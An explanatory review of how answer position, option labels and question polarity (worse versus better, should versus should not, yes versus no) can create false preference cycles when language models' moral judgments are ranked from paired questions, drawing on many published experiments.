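# How option order, labels and question polarity create false preference cycles in language models' moral judgments

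## How moral rankings are drawn from paired questions

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and writes by drawing from them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People ask them moral questions, and researchers have tried to find out which wrongs a model treats as more serious. One common method is the pairwise comparison, a question that presents two options, of which the model must choose one. A researcher can build a ranking from enough of these choices.

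The method dates from about the 1920s, and morality was one of its first subjects. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone used it to measure how serious people thought various crimes and offences were. According to *Ideometrics*, a 2025 review of ways to rank ideas, the method is appealing because each choice is easy for the respondent and the choices together yield a numerical scale.

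Work on language models uses almost the same method. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranked 16 values from models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, and found that privacy generally ranked high and creativity low. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) draws on the same collection of dilemmas. The model picks "Action 1" or "Action 2", each dilemma counts as a win for the value behind the chosen action, and the Elo formula, which is also used to rate chess players, turns the wins into a ranking.

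A researcher could ask for ratings instead. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) had models score moral violations from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). But one number per act always gives an order, possibly with ties, so these ratings can't contradict one another the way pairwise choices can.

### A question about two wrongs

Take three everyday wrongs:

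- A: a driver swerves on purpose to run over a squirrel.
- B: a card player cheats in a game against strangers.
- C: a teenager comes home late, ignoring the parents' curfew.

All three are adapted from scenarios that Wasson, Song and colleagues put to five models in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). Human respondents had earlier rated the originals 3.2, 2.6 and 2.3 for wrongness on a five-point scale, so it would not be surprising if a model ranked A worst, then B, then C.

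A full prompt for the first pair might read:

> Here are two things a person might do. Many people would call both of them wrong.
>
> Action 1: A driver swerves on purpose to run over a squirrel.
>
> Action 2: A card player cheats in a game against strangers.
>
> Which action is morally worse? Answer with the number only, 1 or 2.

The letters A, B and C are shorthand for the acts and don't appear in the prompt, which labels the options "1" and "2". The prompt also doesn't allow answers such as "equally bad" or "it depends". Several of its features are unrelated to the acts themselves: which act comes first, whether the options are labelled with digits or letters, and whether the question asks for the worse act or the better one.

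### Two ways to read the answer

A model writes one token at a time, such as a word, a piece of a word or a number. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one and adds it to the text. The same prompt can therefore produce "1" on one occasion and "2" on the next.

Researchers want to measure the model's choice probability, which *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) defines as the summed probability of every reply that expresses the choice. For example, "1", "Action 1" and "Running over the squirrel is worse" would all count toward act A. Researchers can't add up the probabilities of all possible replies, so in practice they use two shortcuts.

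The first method is to sample replies by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If the model picks the squirrel in 75 of 100 replies, the estimated probability is 0.75. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used this method in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asking seven models about each pair repeatedly and discarding replies that named neither option. Sampling works with any model that answers questions, including one that reasons at length before answering. It is also the only choice when a provider hides the token probabilities, as *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) notes many do. However, estimates from few replies are imprecise. Over ten replies, a model equally likely to pick either option will give a split of 7 to 3 or wider about one time in three.

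The second shortcut stops the process before anything is drawn and reads the first-token probabilities. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.24, with the remaining 0.04 scattered over other tokens such as "Both". The researcher drops the remainder and rescales:

$$P(\text{squirrel worse}) = \frac{0.72}{0.72 + 0.24} = 0.75$$

The discarded share of the probability is usually small. In the five models that Wasson and colleagues tested, the two digits together received between 98.4% and 99.99% of the probability on average. The researchers also did not need to repeat queries, because identical prompts returned identical probabilities.

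This shortcut forced Wasson and colleagues to leave out Anthropic's Claude, which does not expose the probabilities, and to switch off reasoning in the models they kept. A first token may also be a poor guide to what the model would have written with more room. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* warns that the two can differ substantially, although in its own tests the model's action nearly always followed the answer token. A ranking from first tokens therefore describes a model's immediate answers and may not hold after longer deliberation.

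### From verdicts to a ranking, or to a cycle

With $n$ acts there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so three acts give three pairs, seven give 21 and fifty give 1,225. Once the researcher has a verdict on every pair, the simplest way to rank the acts is to count wins, where a "win" means that the model picked the act as the worse one. Suppose the model picks the squirrel as worse than both the cheating and the curfew, and the cheating as worse than the curfew. The squirrel then has two wins, the cheating has one and the curfew has none, so they rank in that order from worst to least bad.

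These verdicts are transitive. Transitivity is the property that if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C.

If the verdict on one pair is reversed, the model still judges the squirrel worse than the cheating and the cheating worse than the curfew, but it now judges the curfew worse than the squirrel. Each act is judged worse in one pair, so any ranking of the three contradicts at least one verdict. This is a preference cycle, in which A is judged worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. No wrongness scores can reproduce it, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

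Cycles can easily arise by chance when there are few acts. Three acts form three pairs, and two possible verdicts on each pair make eight patterns, of which six are orderings and two are cycles, so random verdicts would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* used this count as its chance baseline for fish. With more acts, random verdicts rarely form an ordering. Wasson and colleagues point out that for seven acts, only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns, or 0.24%, are orderings. If all 21 verdicts on seven acts fall into a perfect order, something systematic almost certainly produced them, though it need not have been a moral view.

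### Answers as probabilities

So far each pair has had a single verdict, which is a simplification even for people. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) opens with the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 remark that people who face the same choice repeatedly often vary in which option they pick, so preference must be defined in terms of probability. Language models' answers vary between samples in much the same way. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten of Meta's Llama models choices between gambles under ten random seeds. They argued that a deterministic rule cannot be tested directly on replies that vary, so it needs a probabilistic version.

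Write $P_{AB}$ for the probability that the model picks A as the worse act when the question pairs it with B. Weak stochastic transitivity applies the rule to majority verdicts. For any three acts,

$$\text{if } P_{AB} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } P_{BC} \ge \tfrac12, \text{ then } P_{AC} \ge \tfrac12.$$

Only the side of one half matters here, so a rate of 0.51 counts for as much as 0.99. Strong stochastic transitivity asks for more:

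$$\text{if } P_{AB} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } P_{BC} \ge \tfrac12, \text{ then } P_{AC} \ge \max(P_{AB}, P_{BC}).$$

The stricter rule assumes that A and C are the two acts furthest apart. If the model can rank the squirrel against the cheating, and the cheating against the curfew, then ranking the squirrel against the curfew should be at least as easy as either of those comparisons.

Suppose a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These rates pass the weak test because all three are above 50% and fit the order A, B, C. They fail the strong test because 70% is less than 90%.

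Neither test assumes anything about how the chooser works internally. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* applies the same two formulas to worms choosing between odours. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate a drawback of this generality with a story about two academic advisers. The first meets a student at one of three places, always choosing whichever is nearest to the room where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings in turn. Over a term she picks the alumni center over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times in three. Her majority choices form a cycle and fail the weak test, even though she had a consistent order of preference every day.

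The second adviser has the rates 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 and passes the weak test, but no mixture of days that each follow a ranking could produce those rates. A loses to B on 10% of days and B loses to C on 10%, so if every day followed a ranking, A would lose to C on at most 20% of days. The second adviser has A losing to C on 30%. A cycle in majority verdicts shows that no single ranking matches the majority verdict on every pair. It leaves open what changed from one choice to another, and whether the change had anything to do with the merits of the options.

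### A score behind the choices

Most ranking methods go a step further and suppose that each act has a latent score, a number for how wrong the model judges it to be. ("Judges" is shorthand for a pattern in the choices, and implies nothing about feeling or conscience.) Nobody observes the score directly. In the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is the usual way to connect scores with choices, the choice probability depends only on the difference between two scores:

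$$P_{AB} = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The Elo formula is the same equation with scores on a different scale.

If the squirrel has a score of 2, the cheating 1 and the curfew 0, the model picks the squirrel over the cheating with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, the cheating over the curfew also with probability 0.73, and the squirrel over the curfew with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. The last probability is the largest because the gap between the squirrel and the curfew is the sum of the other two gaps, and $\sigma$ is an increasing function. Any set of Bradley–Terry scores therefore satisfies both strong and weak stochastic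 transitivity. Rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 for the same three pairs don't fit any set of scores, even though they contain no cycle. A rate of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and the odds for the first two pairs multiply to 81 to 1, so the model would have to pick the squirrel over the curfew almost 99% of the time.

In practice, researchers use the formula in reverse, starting with the choices and finding the scores that make them most probable. This produces a ranking for nearly any data, even when the choices form a cycle. Suppose the squirrel beats the cheating 90% of the time, the cheating beats the curfew 90% of the time, and the curfew beats the squirrel 60% of the time. These choices form a cycle, but the best-fitting scores still rank the squirrel first at about 0.42, the cheating second at 0 and the curfew third at about −0.42. Those scores predict that the squirrel beats the curfew 70%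 of the time, although it did so only 40% of the time. Readers who see only the published ranking can't detect this mismatch.

Chawla and colleagues observe that earlier researchers who noticed the mismatch mostly attributed it to sampling noise around one latent ranking. That explanation is sometimes right, especially with ten replies per pair, but it cannot account for a cycle in first-token probabilities, which involve no sampling. Such a cycle may mean that the model has no single ranking of wrongs, but arbitrary features of the prompt can also change an answer. A model may have a position bias, which favors the option printed first or last, or a label bias, which favors a particular identifier such as "1". Its verdicts may also depend on polarity, meaning whether the question asks for the worse act or the better. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore lists consistency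 under reordering and under negation, along with transitivity, as properties to test. The Bradley–Terry formula has a term for each act but none for the layout or wording of the question, so it cannot show whether a cycle among the squirrel, the cards and the curfew comes from the model's judgment of the acts or from the way the researcher put the question.

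## Position and label: how a slot or a letter can decide the answer

In the prompt about the squirrel and the card game, the squirrel option comes first and is labeled "1". A model that answers "1" may be judging the squirrel option worse than the cheating, but a position bias or a label bias could produce the same answer.

Position bias is a tendency to choose a particular place in the list, whichever option is there, and label bias is a tendency to choose a particular label, wherever it appears. The usual layout can't separate them, because the first line always has the first label. Swapping the two acts doesn't separate them either if "1" stays at the top, because either bias would move the answer from the squirrel to the cheating.

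*PageRecall* (2026) tested how well AI systems answer questions from research papers. Over 50 multiple-choice questions, the system chose A and B eight times each, C 12 times and D 22 times, although the correct answers were probably spread almost evenly. D was also the last option, so the results don't show whether the system favored the letter or the position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four slots and found that some models avoided D. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so that experiment couldn't separate the two biases either.

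### Four layouts instead of two

Printing the labels out of order in half of the prompts separates the effect of position from the effect of the label. The squirrel option can come first or second and can be labeled "1" or "2", which makes four layouts. The table shows which act a model would pick as worse if only one factor decided its answer.

| Layout | Printed lines | Only the acts matter (squirrel worse) | Only the first line attracts | Only the label "1" attracts |
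|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1: squirrel, 2: cheating | squirrel | squirrel | squirrel |
| Acts swapped | 1: cheating, 2: squirrel | squirrel | cheating | cheating |
| Labels swapped | 2: squirrel, 1: cheating | squirrel | squirrel | cheating |
| Whole lines swapped | 2: cheating, 1: squirrel | squirrel | cheating | squirrel |

The two bias columns agree as long as "1" stands above "2", and disagree once the labels run out of order.

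Real models mix all three influences. A simple way to write the mixture uses log-odds, the scale on which Bradley–Terry scores already sit:

$$L = d + p\,x + \ell\,z$$

Here $L$ is the log-odds that the model picks the squirrel, $d$ is the part due to the acts themselves, $p$ is the pull toward the first line, and $\ell$ is the pull toward the label "1". The variable $x$ is 1 if the squirrel comes first and −1 if it comes second, and $z$ is 1 if the squirrel is labeled "1" and −1 if it is labeled "2".

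Suppose the model picks the squirrel 82% of the time in the original layout and 38% of the time after the acts swap places. The log-odds are 1.5 and −0.5, so $d$ is 0.5 and $p + \ell$ is 1. Those two layouts can't show how the total of 1 divides between line and label. Swapping only the labels can. If the whole pull comes from position, the squirrel will still get 82%, and if it all comes from the label, the squirrel will drop to 38%. With all four layouts, both pulls follow from simple sums:

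$$p = \frac{L_{\text{original}} + L_{\text{labels}} - L_{\text{acts}} - L_{\text{lines}}}{4}, \qquad \ell = \frac{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{labels}} - L_{\text{acts}} + L_{\text{lines}}}{4}$$

The subscripts name what the researcher has swapped.

The two pulls can also oppose each other. For example, a model might have the same $d$ of 0.5, a pull of 1 toward the last line and a pull of 1 toward the label "1". It picks the squirrel 62% of the time both in the original layout and after the acts swap, so an ordinary test finds no bias. The rate falls to 18% if the researcher swaps only the labels, and rises to 92% if the researcher swaps the whole lines, labels included.

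The sums assume that each pull is equally strong in every layout. That may be wrong, since a model may react to the unusual order of a list that starts with "2". Researchers can avoid this problem by using labels with no natural order.

### The letter or the slot?

The best-known argument that option labels bias answers comes from Zheng and colleagues' *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023; ICLR 2024). They tested 20 models on three benchmarks and concluded that models favor certain options mainly because of token bias, a tendency to give some option letters more probability than others regardless of the content. They also found position bias, but it was less regular and depended on the model and task.

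In *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review evidence on how option letters affect models' answers. On 1,000 balanced questions, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 favored C at 32.3%. Moving the letters to different positions changed the unevenness of the answers very little, but removing the letters reduced the unevenness from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct.

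In the Falcon result, nearly half of the unevenness remained after the letters were removed, so the letters cannot explain that part. Removing them also means that a model can no longer answer with a letter, so researchers have to compare the probabilities of the full option texts. When Zheng and colleagues did this, accuracy on one of the benchmarks fell by seven points. Part of the reduction in unevenness could therefore come from the new way of reading the answer.

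A more recent experiment points to position rather than label. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, asked models that can read images to pick the best of three or four pictures for a prompt. A model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) chose the first picture in 48.8% of 900 calls, against 27.8% expected by chance. When Seo replaced the letters A to D with two-character codes unrelated to the order, the first picture's share rose slightly to 51.8%, so a preference for the letter A can't explain the result.

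The task was quite different from a moral comparison, and a larger, eight-billion-parameter model from the same family chose the first picture only 27.3% of the time. But the experiment shows that a strong position bias can exist without familiar labels. In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues also treat option order and label tokens as separate influences and report that both matter. Which one is larger seems to depend on the model and the task, so comparing their effects on moral judgments requires tests that use moral questions.

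### Moral questions in more than one layout

Zhou, Guo and colleagues used all four layouts in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024). They gave twelve models 1,367 scenarios from the MoralChoice dataset, each with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as reporting a student who cheats instead of assaulting the student. The other 680 are ambiguous, such as whether to help a dying parent end their life. For each changed layout, the researchers counted how often the model chose the same action as in the original.

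The table gives results for three models on the ambiguous scenarios, under the labels "A" and "B", beside what a pure bias would produce.

| | Actions swapped | Labels swapped | Whole lines swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure position bias | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pure label bias | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2b | 31.9% | 88.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama-2-13b | 18.7% | 10.7% | 90.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 87.6% | 87.9% | 86.3% |

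Gemma-2b mostly chose by slot, while Llama-2-13b mostly chose by letter, which was usually B according to Zhou and colleagues. Mixtral chose the same action about seven times in eight regardless of layout. So even within one moral dataset, neither slot nor letter has the stronger effect in every model.

Some results look like the opposing pulls in the worked example. On the clear scenarios, Gemma-7b kept its choice 81.2% of the time when the actions were swapped and 99.0% when whole lines were swapped, but only 28.8% when only the labels were swapped. Neither bias alone fits these numbers, but a pull toward the last line combined with a pull toward "A" would, because the two would largely cancel in the usual layout and reinforce each other when "A" came last. GPT-3.5 showed a milder version of this pattern, at 90.8%, 98.3% and 46.6%.

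Consistency averaged 84.8% on the clear scenarios and 60.7% on the ambiguous ones, as the log-odds formula would predict. In the ambiguous scenarios, the probabilities models assigned to their chosen option clustered around 0.6. A pull of 0.5 in log-odds can lower a probability of 0.6 to 0.48, reversing the verdict, but it would lower 0.95 only to 0.92. An option's position or label therefore has the most influence when the acts are close in wrongness, which is when a researcher most needs help ranking them.

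Changing the labels from "A" and "B" to "C" and "D" raised GPT-3.5's average consistency from 53.9% to 68.8% on the ambiguous scenarios but lowered it from 78.3% to 43.0% on the clear ones. When Zhou and colleagues dropped the labels and had the model repeat the action it preferred, consistency was 71.6% on the ambiguous scenarios and 96.9% on the clear ones.

#### The Moral Machine

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed how a bias of this kind can be mistaken for moral values. They repeated a study in which Takemoto gave language models dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the model must say whether "Case 1" or "Case 2" is better, where each case spares some people and kills others. Takemoto had reported what the models seemed to value, such as saving more lives.

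Oh and Demberg found that the program that generated the dilemmas hadn't divided the cases evenly between the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2". In dilemmas between old and young people, the case favoring the old was Case 1 in 6,385 dilemmas and Case 2 in 2,071. Any preference for Case 1 would therefore look like a preference for old people. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama-2-7B chose "(B)" in nearly every valid answer, and almost all of its apparent values reversed.

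They then generated balanced dilemmas. One version of the OLMo model chose Case 2 in 99% of 50,000 dilemmas, so it had almost no moral preferences to measure. Larger models such as GPT-4 divided their answers more evenly and did show preferences, though these often differed from the ones Takemoto had reported.

Oh and Demberg also compared the original layout with one that swapped the labels and one that swapped the content, which covers three of the four layouts. Mistral-7B changed its chosen case in 10% of dilemmas when the labels swapped and in 78% when the content swapped. This is roughly what we would expect from a model that followed the slot, since it would keep its choice when the labels moved and change it when the content did. Oh and Demberg seem to be mistaken in interpreting the result as a preference for a specific label, because a model with that preference would change its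 choice almost every time the labels moved. The 10% is probably noise, since they sampled the answers and replacing one separator in the prompt with another changed 11.5% of them.

Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, changed 37% of its choices when the labels were swapped and 19% when the content was swapped. Position and label biases that pull in opposite directions could produce this, as they could for Gemma-7b, but it is hard to be sure without results for swapping whole lines.

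#### Dilemmas between two goods

The effects of order can also be small. For *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) wrote 1,730 dilemmas with the help of two language models. In each dilemma, both actions serve some value, such as truth or loyalty. They tested 20 models with four prompts. Two prompts asked the model to choose an action, and the other two asked whether the first action was better than the second. Each pair presented the actions in both orders.

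Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same action in both orders of the direct question in 96.1% of dilemmas, and GPT-3.5 did so in 94.8%. Agreement across all four prompts was lower, at 82.7% and 68.7%. Some decline is expected because four answers have more chances to disagree than two. Random guessing would give the same action on two prompts half the time, and on four prompts one time in eight. Even so, GPT-3.5's agreement fell far more when the question changed than when the order changed. None of the four prompts swapped only the labels, so the study can't show how much of the order effect comes from the slot and how much from the label.

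Yuan and colleagues reported that the models preferred truth to loyalty in 93.48% of cases. They calculated this only from dilemmas where a model gave the same answer to all four prompts, and left out the nine least consistent models. The figure fairly describes the stable answers, but it excludes the dilemmas that the wording or order decided.

#### Who comes first in the sentence

One contrast between models and people concerns a different kind of order, which of two people a comparison mentions first. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o to rate a stranger called Person X. In one pilot study, a man and a woman had each done the same thing, such as putting out a fire, and Person X said that the man was more likely to be a firefighter. The models rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this was,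 on scales from 1 to 7. The comparison mentioned the man first in half of the trials and the woman first in the other half.

The order of mention had a large effect on both models' ratings. Its effect size (η², roughly the share of the variation in ratings associated with a factor) was 0.116 for Claude and 0.269 for GPT-4o. In about 600 people, it was 0.002 and not statistically significant. The effect also differed greatly between butchers, firefighters and construction workers in both models, but not in people.

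This shows only that the order of words can affect a moral rating, not that there was position or label bias in the sense used for paired questions, because there were no answer options to reorder. Even that finding needs some caution. In the main study's version about doctors, the order changed together with the claim, so Person X said either that the man was more likely to be a doctor or that the woman was less likely. An earlier pilot about doctors found no order effect in models or people, but Claude gave the lowest possible rating on every scale in 99.5% of its answers there, so an order effect could hardly have appeared in its ratings. Order did affect people in a probability task from the same research, where the sequence of the questions changed their estimates, though less than the models'.

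The newest model in these four studies of moral judgment is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

### What might cause the pull

Zheng and colleagues attribute the label preferences to models starting with unequal probabilities for the answer tokens. One reason may be that some tokens are more common in writing, as "A" is compared with "D", but this can't be the only one, since GPT-3.5 favored C and Llama-2-13b favored B. Unequal starting probabilities fit models whose choices follow a letter when it moves to another line, but they can't account for Seo's image judge, which favored the first picture even when the pictures were labeled with arbitrary codes.

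The way researchers read a model's answer may exaggerate the effect of position and label. *Look at the Text* (2024) examined the mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers. As its subtitle suggests, models trained to follow instructions are more robust when researchers use the written answers. A strong preference for one letter might therefore affect a ranking based on first-token probabilities more than one based on written answers.

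Two other proposed causes are causal attention and position encoding. Most language models use causal attention, in which each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The model can therefore use the first act when it processes the second, but not the reverse. Models also have some form of position encoding, which represents where each token stands and could make nearby or recent text count for more.

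Causal attention and position encoding both make order effects possible, but there is little evidence that they cause these biases. None of the moral studies changed a model's attention or position encoding to see whether the bias went away. Zhou and colleagues' twelve models all use causal attention, yet some favored a slot, some favored a letter, and some favored neither. Causal attention alone therefore can't determine which option a model favors, and training presumably matters a lot.

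*One Bias After Another* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause. It studied reward models, which score other models' replies during training. The researchers found directions in a model's internal activity that tracked whether the selected answer was A, B, C or D, and then removed them. In DeBERTa, an older model, this reduced the spread in accuracy between answer positions on a set of mathematics questions from 27.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the spread barely changed, from 7.6 to 7.7. So in some models the bias seems to depend on a simple internal signal that researchers can remove. It is unclear whether that signal represents the position or the letter, because each letter always appeared in the same position in the prompts.

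*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models generally had less position bias on multiple-choice questions, and that adding "Let's think step by step" reduced it in almost every model tested. But giving five worked examples without reasoning made the bias worse in some models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, so the bias can come partly from the prompt. Size doesn't reliably predict consistency on moral questions, however. Zhou and colleagues found Llama-2-7b more consistent overall than Llama-2-70b, which is ten times larger.

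The favored slot can also change from one question to the next within the same model. Seo's larger image judge chose the first picture about as often as chance would predict, yet reordering the pictures changed its choice on 43% of prompts. Seo had it give its most probable answer each time, so random sampling can't explain the changes. Order must have helped the first picture on some prompts and hurt it on others, and these effects canceled out overall. A model can therefore choose each slot equally often across a set of moral comparisons while the order still decides many individual verdicts.

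## Polarity: asking which is worse, which is better, or whether to approve

A researcher could change "worse" to "better" in the prompt about the squirrel and the card game and leave everything else alone. This polarity flip is a simple test of coherence. If a model has to choose one of the two acts each time, it should not pick the same act as both worse and better.

Because answers vary, the test applies to rates. The probability of picking the squirrel as worse and the probability of picking it as better should add up to 1:

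$$P_{\text{worse}} + P_{\text{better}} = 1$$

If the sum is higher, the squirrel attracts choices under both questions, and the cheating loses both by the same margin.

A model can fail this test without being sensitive to the words "worse" and "better". In an earlier example, the acts contributed 0.5 in log-odds toward calling the squirrel worse, while the first line and the label "1" together contributed 1. If those contributions stay the same when the question changes, the model answers as follows.

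| Where the squirrel stands | Picked as worse | Picked as better | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line, labeled "1" | 82% | 62% | 144% |
| Second line, labeled "2" | 38% | 18% | 56% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 100% |

In the first layout, the model seems to contradict itself about the squirrel. When the acts are swapped, the surplus moves to the cheating, and it disappears when both layouts are combined. Researchers therefore need to balance the layout before they attribute the contradiction to the wording. A surplus that stays with the same act or the same answer word in every layout needs a different explanation.

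### Three kinds of flip

Researchers have reversed questions in several ways, and the logic differs between them.

| Kind of flip | One question | Its reverse | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite comparatives | Which is worse, the cheating or the late return? | Which is better? | A different act each time |
| Negation | "The player should cheat." Agree or disagree? | "The player should not cheat." Agree or disagree? | Agree with one only, or disagree with both |
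| Approve or oppose | Do you approve of the cheating? | Do you oppose it? | Yes to one only, or no to both |

The comparative version is the strictest because if the cheating is worse than the late return, then the late return is by definition better than the cheating. Even a tie would explain little inconsistency, since a model that splits its choices evenly under both questions still picks each option as worse and as better at rates that add up to 1.

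"Should" and "should not" are less strictly opposed. Someone who thinks a woman is free to take a job abroad or turn it down can reject both "She should take it" and "She should not take it". Logicians call such statements contraries, because they can both be false but can't both be true. Approving and opposing are similar, because a person can be neutral. So answering "no" to both questions is sometimes reasonable, but answering "yes" to both is harder to defend.

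### Larger or smaller, more or less

Questions of fact are a useful place to start because mixed values can't explain contradictory answers about which of two rivers is longer. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to compare pairs of rivers, cities, mountains and other things. They used three questions asking for the larger of each pair and three asking for the smaller, and asked each question with the pair in both orders. Models tended to be less accurate when asked for the smaller one. The gap was smaller in larger models and negligible in Qwen3-32B, the largest Qwen model tested.

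When asked for the actual numbers, the same models gave estimates that ranked the pairs more accurately than their direct comparisons did, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. The order of the two names also affected accuracy in every model, more than the other surface cues in the experiment did.

Equal accuracy on both questions doesn't guarantee coherence, though. A model that gets 80% of pairs right in each direction could still contradict itself on up to 40% of them, if its two sets of mistakes didn't overlap. Lehmann and colleagues' comparison of averages suggests that "smaller" was no harder than "larger" for Qwen3-32B, but it doesn't measure how often the model picked the same river as both longer and shorter.

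A comparative word in the prompt can also make a model more likely to answer with that word. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 short arithmetic problems about two people's spending, hours or other quantities, and asked six models whether the second person's total was "more", "less" or "equal". With neutral wording, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered "more" in 26% of the cases where that was wrong, and a small Qwen model did so in 93%. Putting "more" into the prompt raised this error rate in most of the models. Using "less" or "equal" likewise led to more wrong answers that repeated the word, and the error rate for "equal" reached 94% in one case. Letting the models reason in writing reduced the effect but did not remove it.

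Some of these prompts stated that a person "often spends more", which a reader might take as evidence about the answer. The cue word was also one of the permitted answers, so a model could just repeat it. A model that has to reply "1" or "2" can't repeat "worse", so it is risky to assume the effect would be the same size for the squirrel question. Yes-or-no questions are more exposed to this effect because the answer is a positive or negative word.

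### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026) wrote 14 dilemmas for their audit of negation, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Each prompt proposed either that he should rob the store or that he should not, and the model had to agree or disagree. Elkins and Chun requested 30 answers to each version from each of 16 models.

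The table gives the average rates of agreement over all 14 dilemmas. The second column follows from the published rates of disagreement.

| Models | Agreed that the person should | Agreed that the person should not |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (1 to 4 billion parameters) | 24% | 23% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% |

The small models mostly disagreed with whatever proposal they saw. In the robbery dilemma, they agreed 52% of the time that the repairman should rob the store and never agreed that he shouldn't. The US commercial models agreed 40% and 2% of the time, respectively. A researcher who used only the negative wording would conclude that nearly all of these models favored robbery.

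Since the proposals are contraries, a model could coherently reject both by treating the act as optional. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this but argue that it hardly ever happened. Two trained coders read 198 of the responses, including the reasons given after each decision, and found only one that described the act as permissible but not required. They labeled another 12 as uncertain and 11 as refusals, and a model that was uncertain or refusing to answer might also disagree with both proposals. Together these make up 12% of the sample, too few to account for the small models' answers. Treating the act as optional can't explain the Chinese models' answers either. Their two rates add up to 116%, so they must sometimes have agreed with both proposals, which can't both be true.

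The human coding suggests a simpler explanation for much of the pattern, which is that models sometimes judged the act instead of the sentence about it. Of 102 responses counted as support for the act based on their agree-or-disagree answers, 39 were not genuine support, and 25 of those 39 gave reasons against the act. For example, a model that answers "disagree" to "He should not rob the store" and then explains why robbery is wrong is probably disagreeing with the robbery. The answer format encouraged this mistake by requiring the decision before the reasons. Based on the coders' labels, genuine support across all models was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not", a far smaller change than the small models' raw answers suggest. But more than half of the 102 responses came from a more complicated wording with an "if" clause, so the estimate for plain negation is based on few cases.

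Random sampling doesn't seem to cause the instability. When Elkins and Chun had seven of the models give their most probable answer each time, sensitivity to wording did not fall. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was less sensitive than the non-reasoning version, scoring 0.20 compared with 0.47 on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal between two of the four wordings.

### The yes-no bias

A broader change rewords the whole question so that "yes" endorses the opposite course. "Should the parents punish the teenager?" might become "Should the parents let it go?" In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested both models and people with rewordings of this kind. Most of the models leaned toward "no" whichever course it favored, so their advice could change with the wording. The 474 people in the experiment that first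 documented this bias did not show it.

These models also favored inaction more than people did. This effect, called omission bias, is separate from yes-no bias because it concerns the content of the answer. A model with only an omission bias would say "no" to acting and "yes" to refraining, while a model with only a yes-no bias would say "no" to both.

The researchers repeated the test with everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit, such as whether to spend time with a partner or with friends. Human answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, according to 404 Media, a technology news site, while the gaps in four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. Even the most consistent model had about twice the human gap.

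To look for a cause, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version with chatbot training showed both biases. The version without that training didn't, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. This makes chatbot training a plausible source of the biases, at least in this family of models. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training is responsible, or whether the models learned to avoid the word "yes", to avoid endorsing things, or to pick whichever answer came last.

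### Word, position or verdict?

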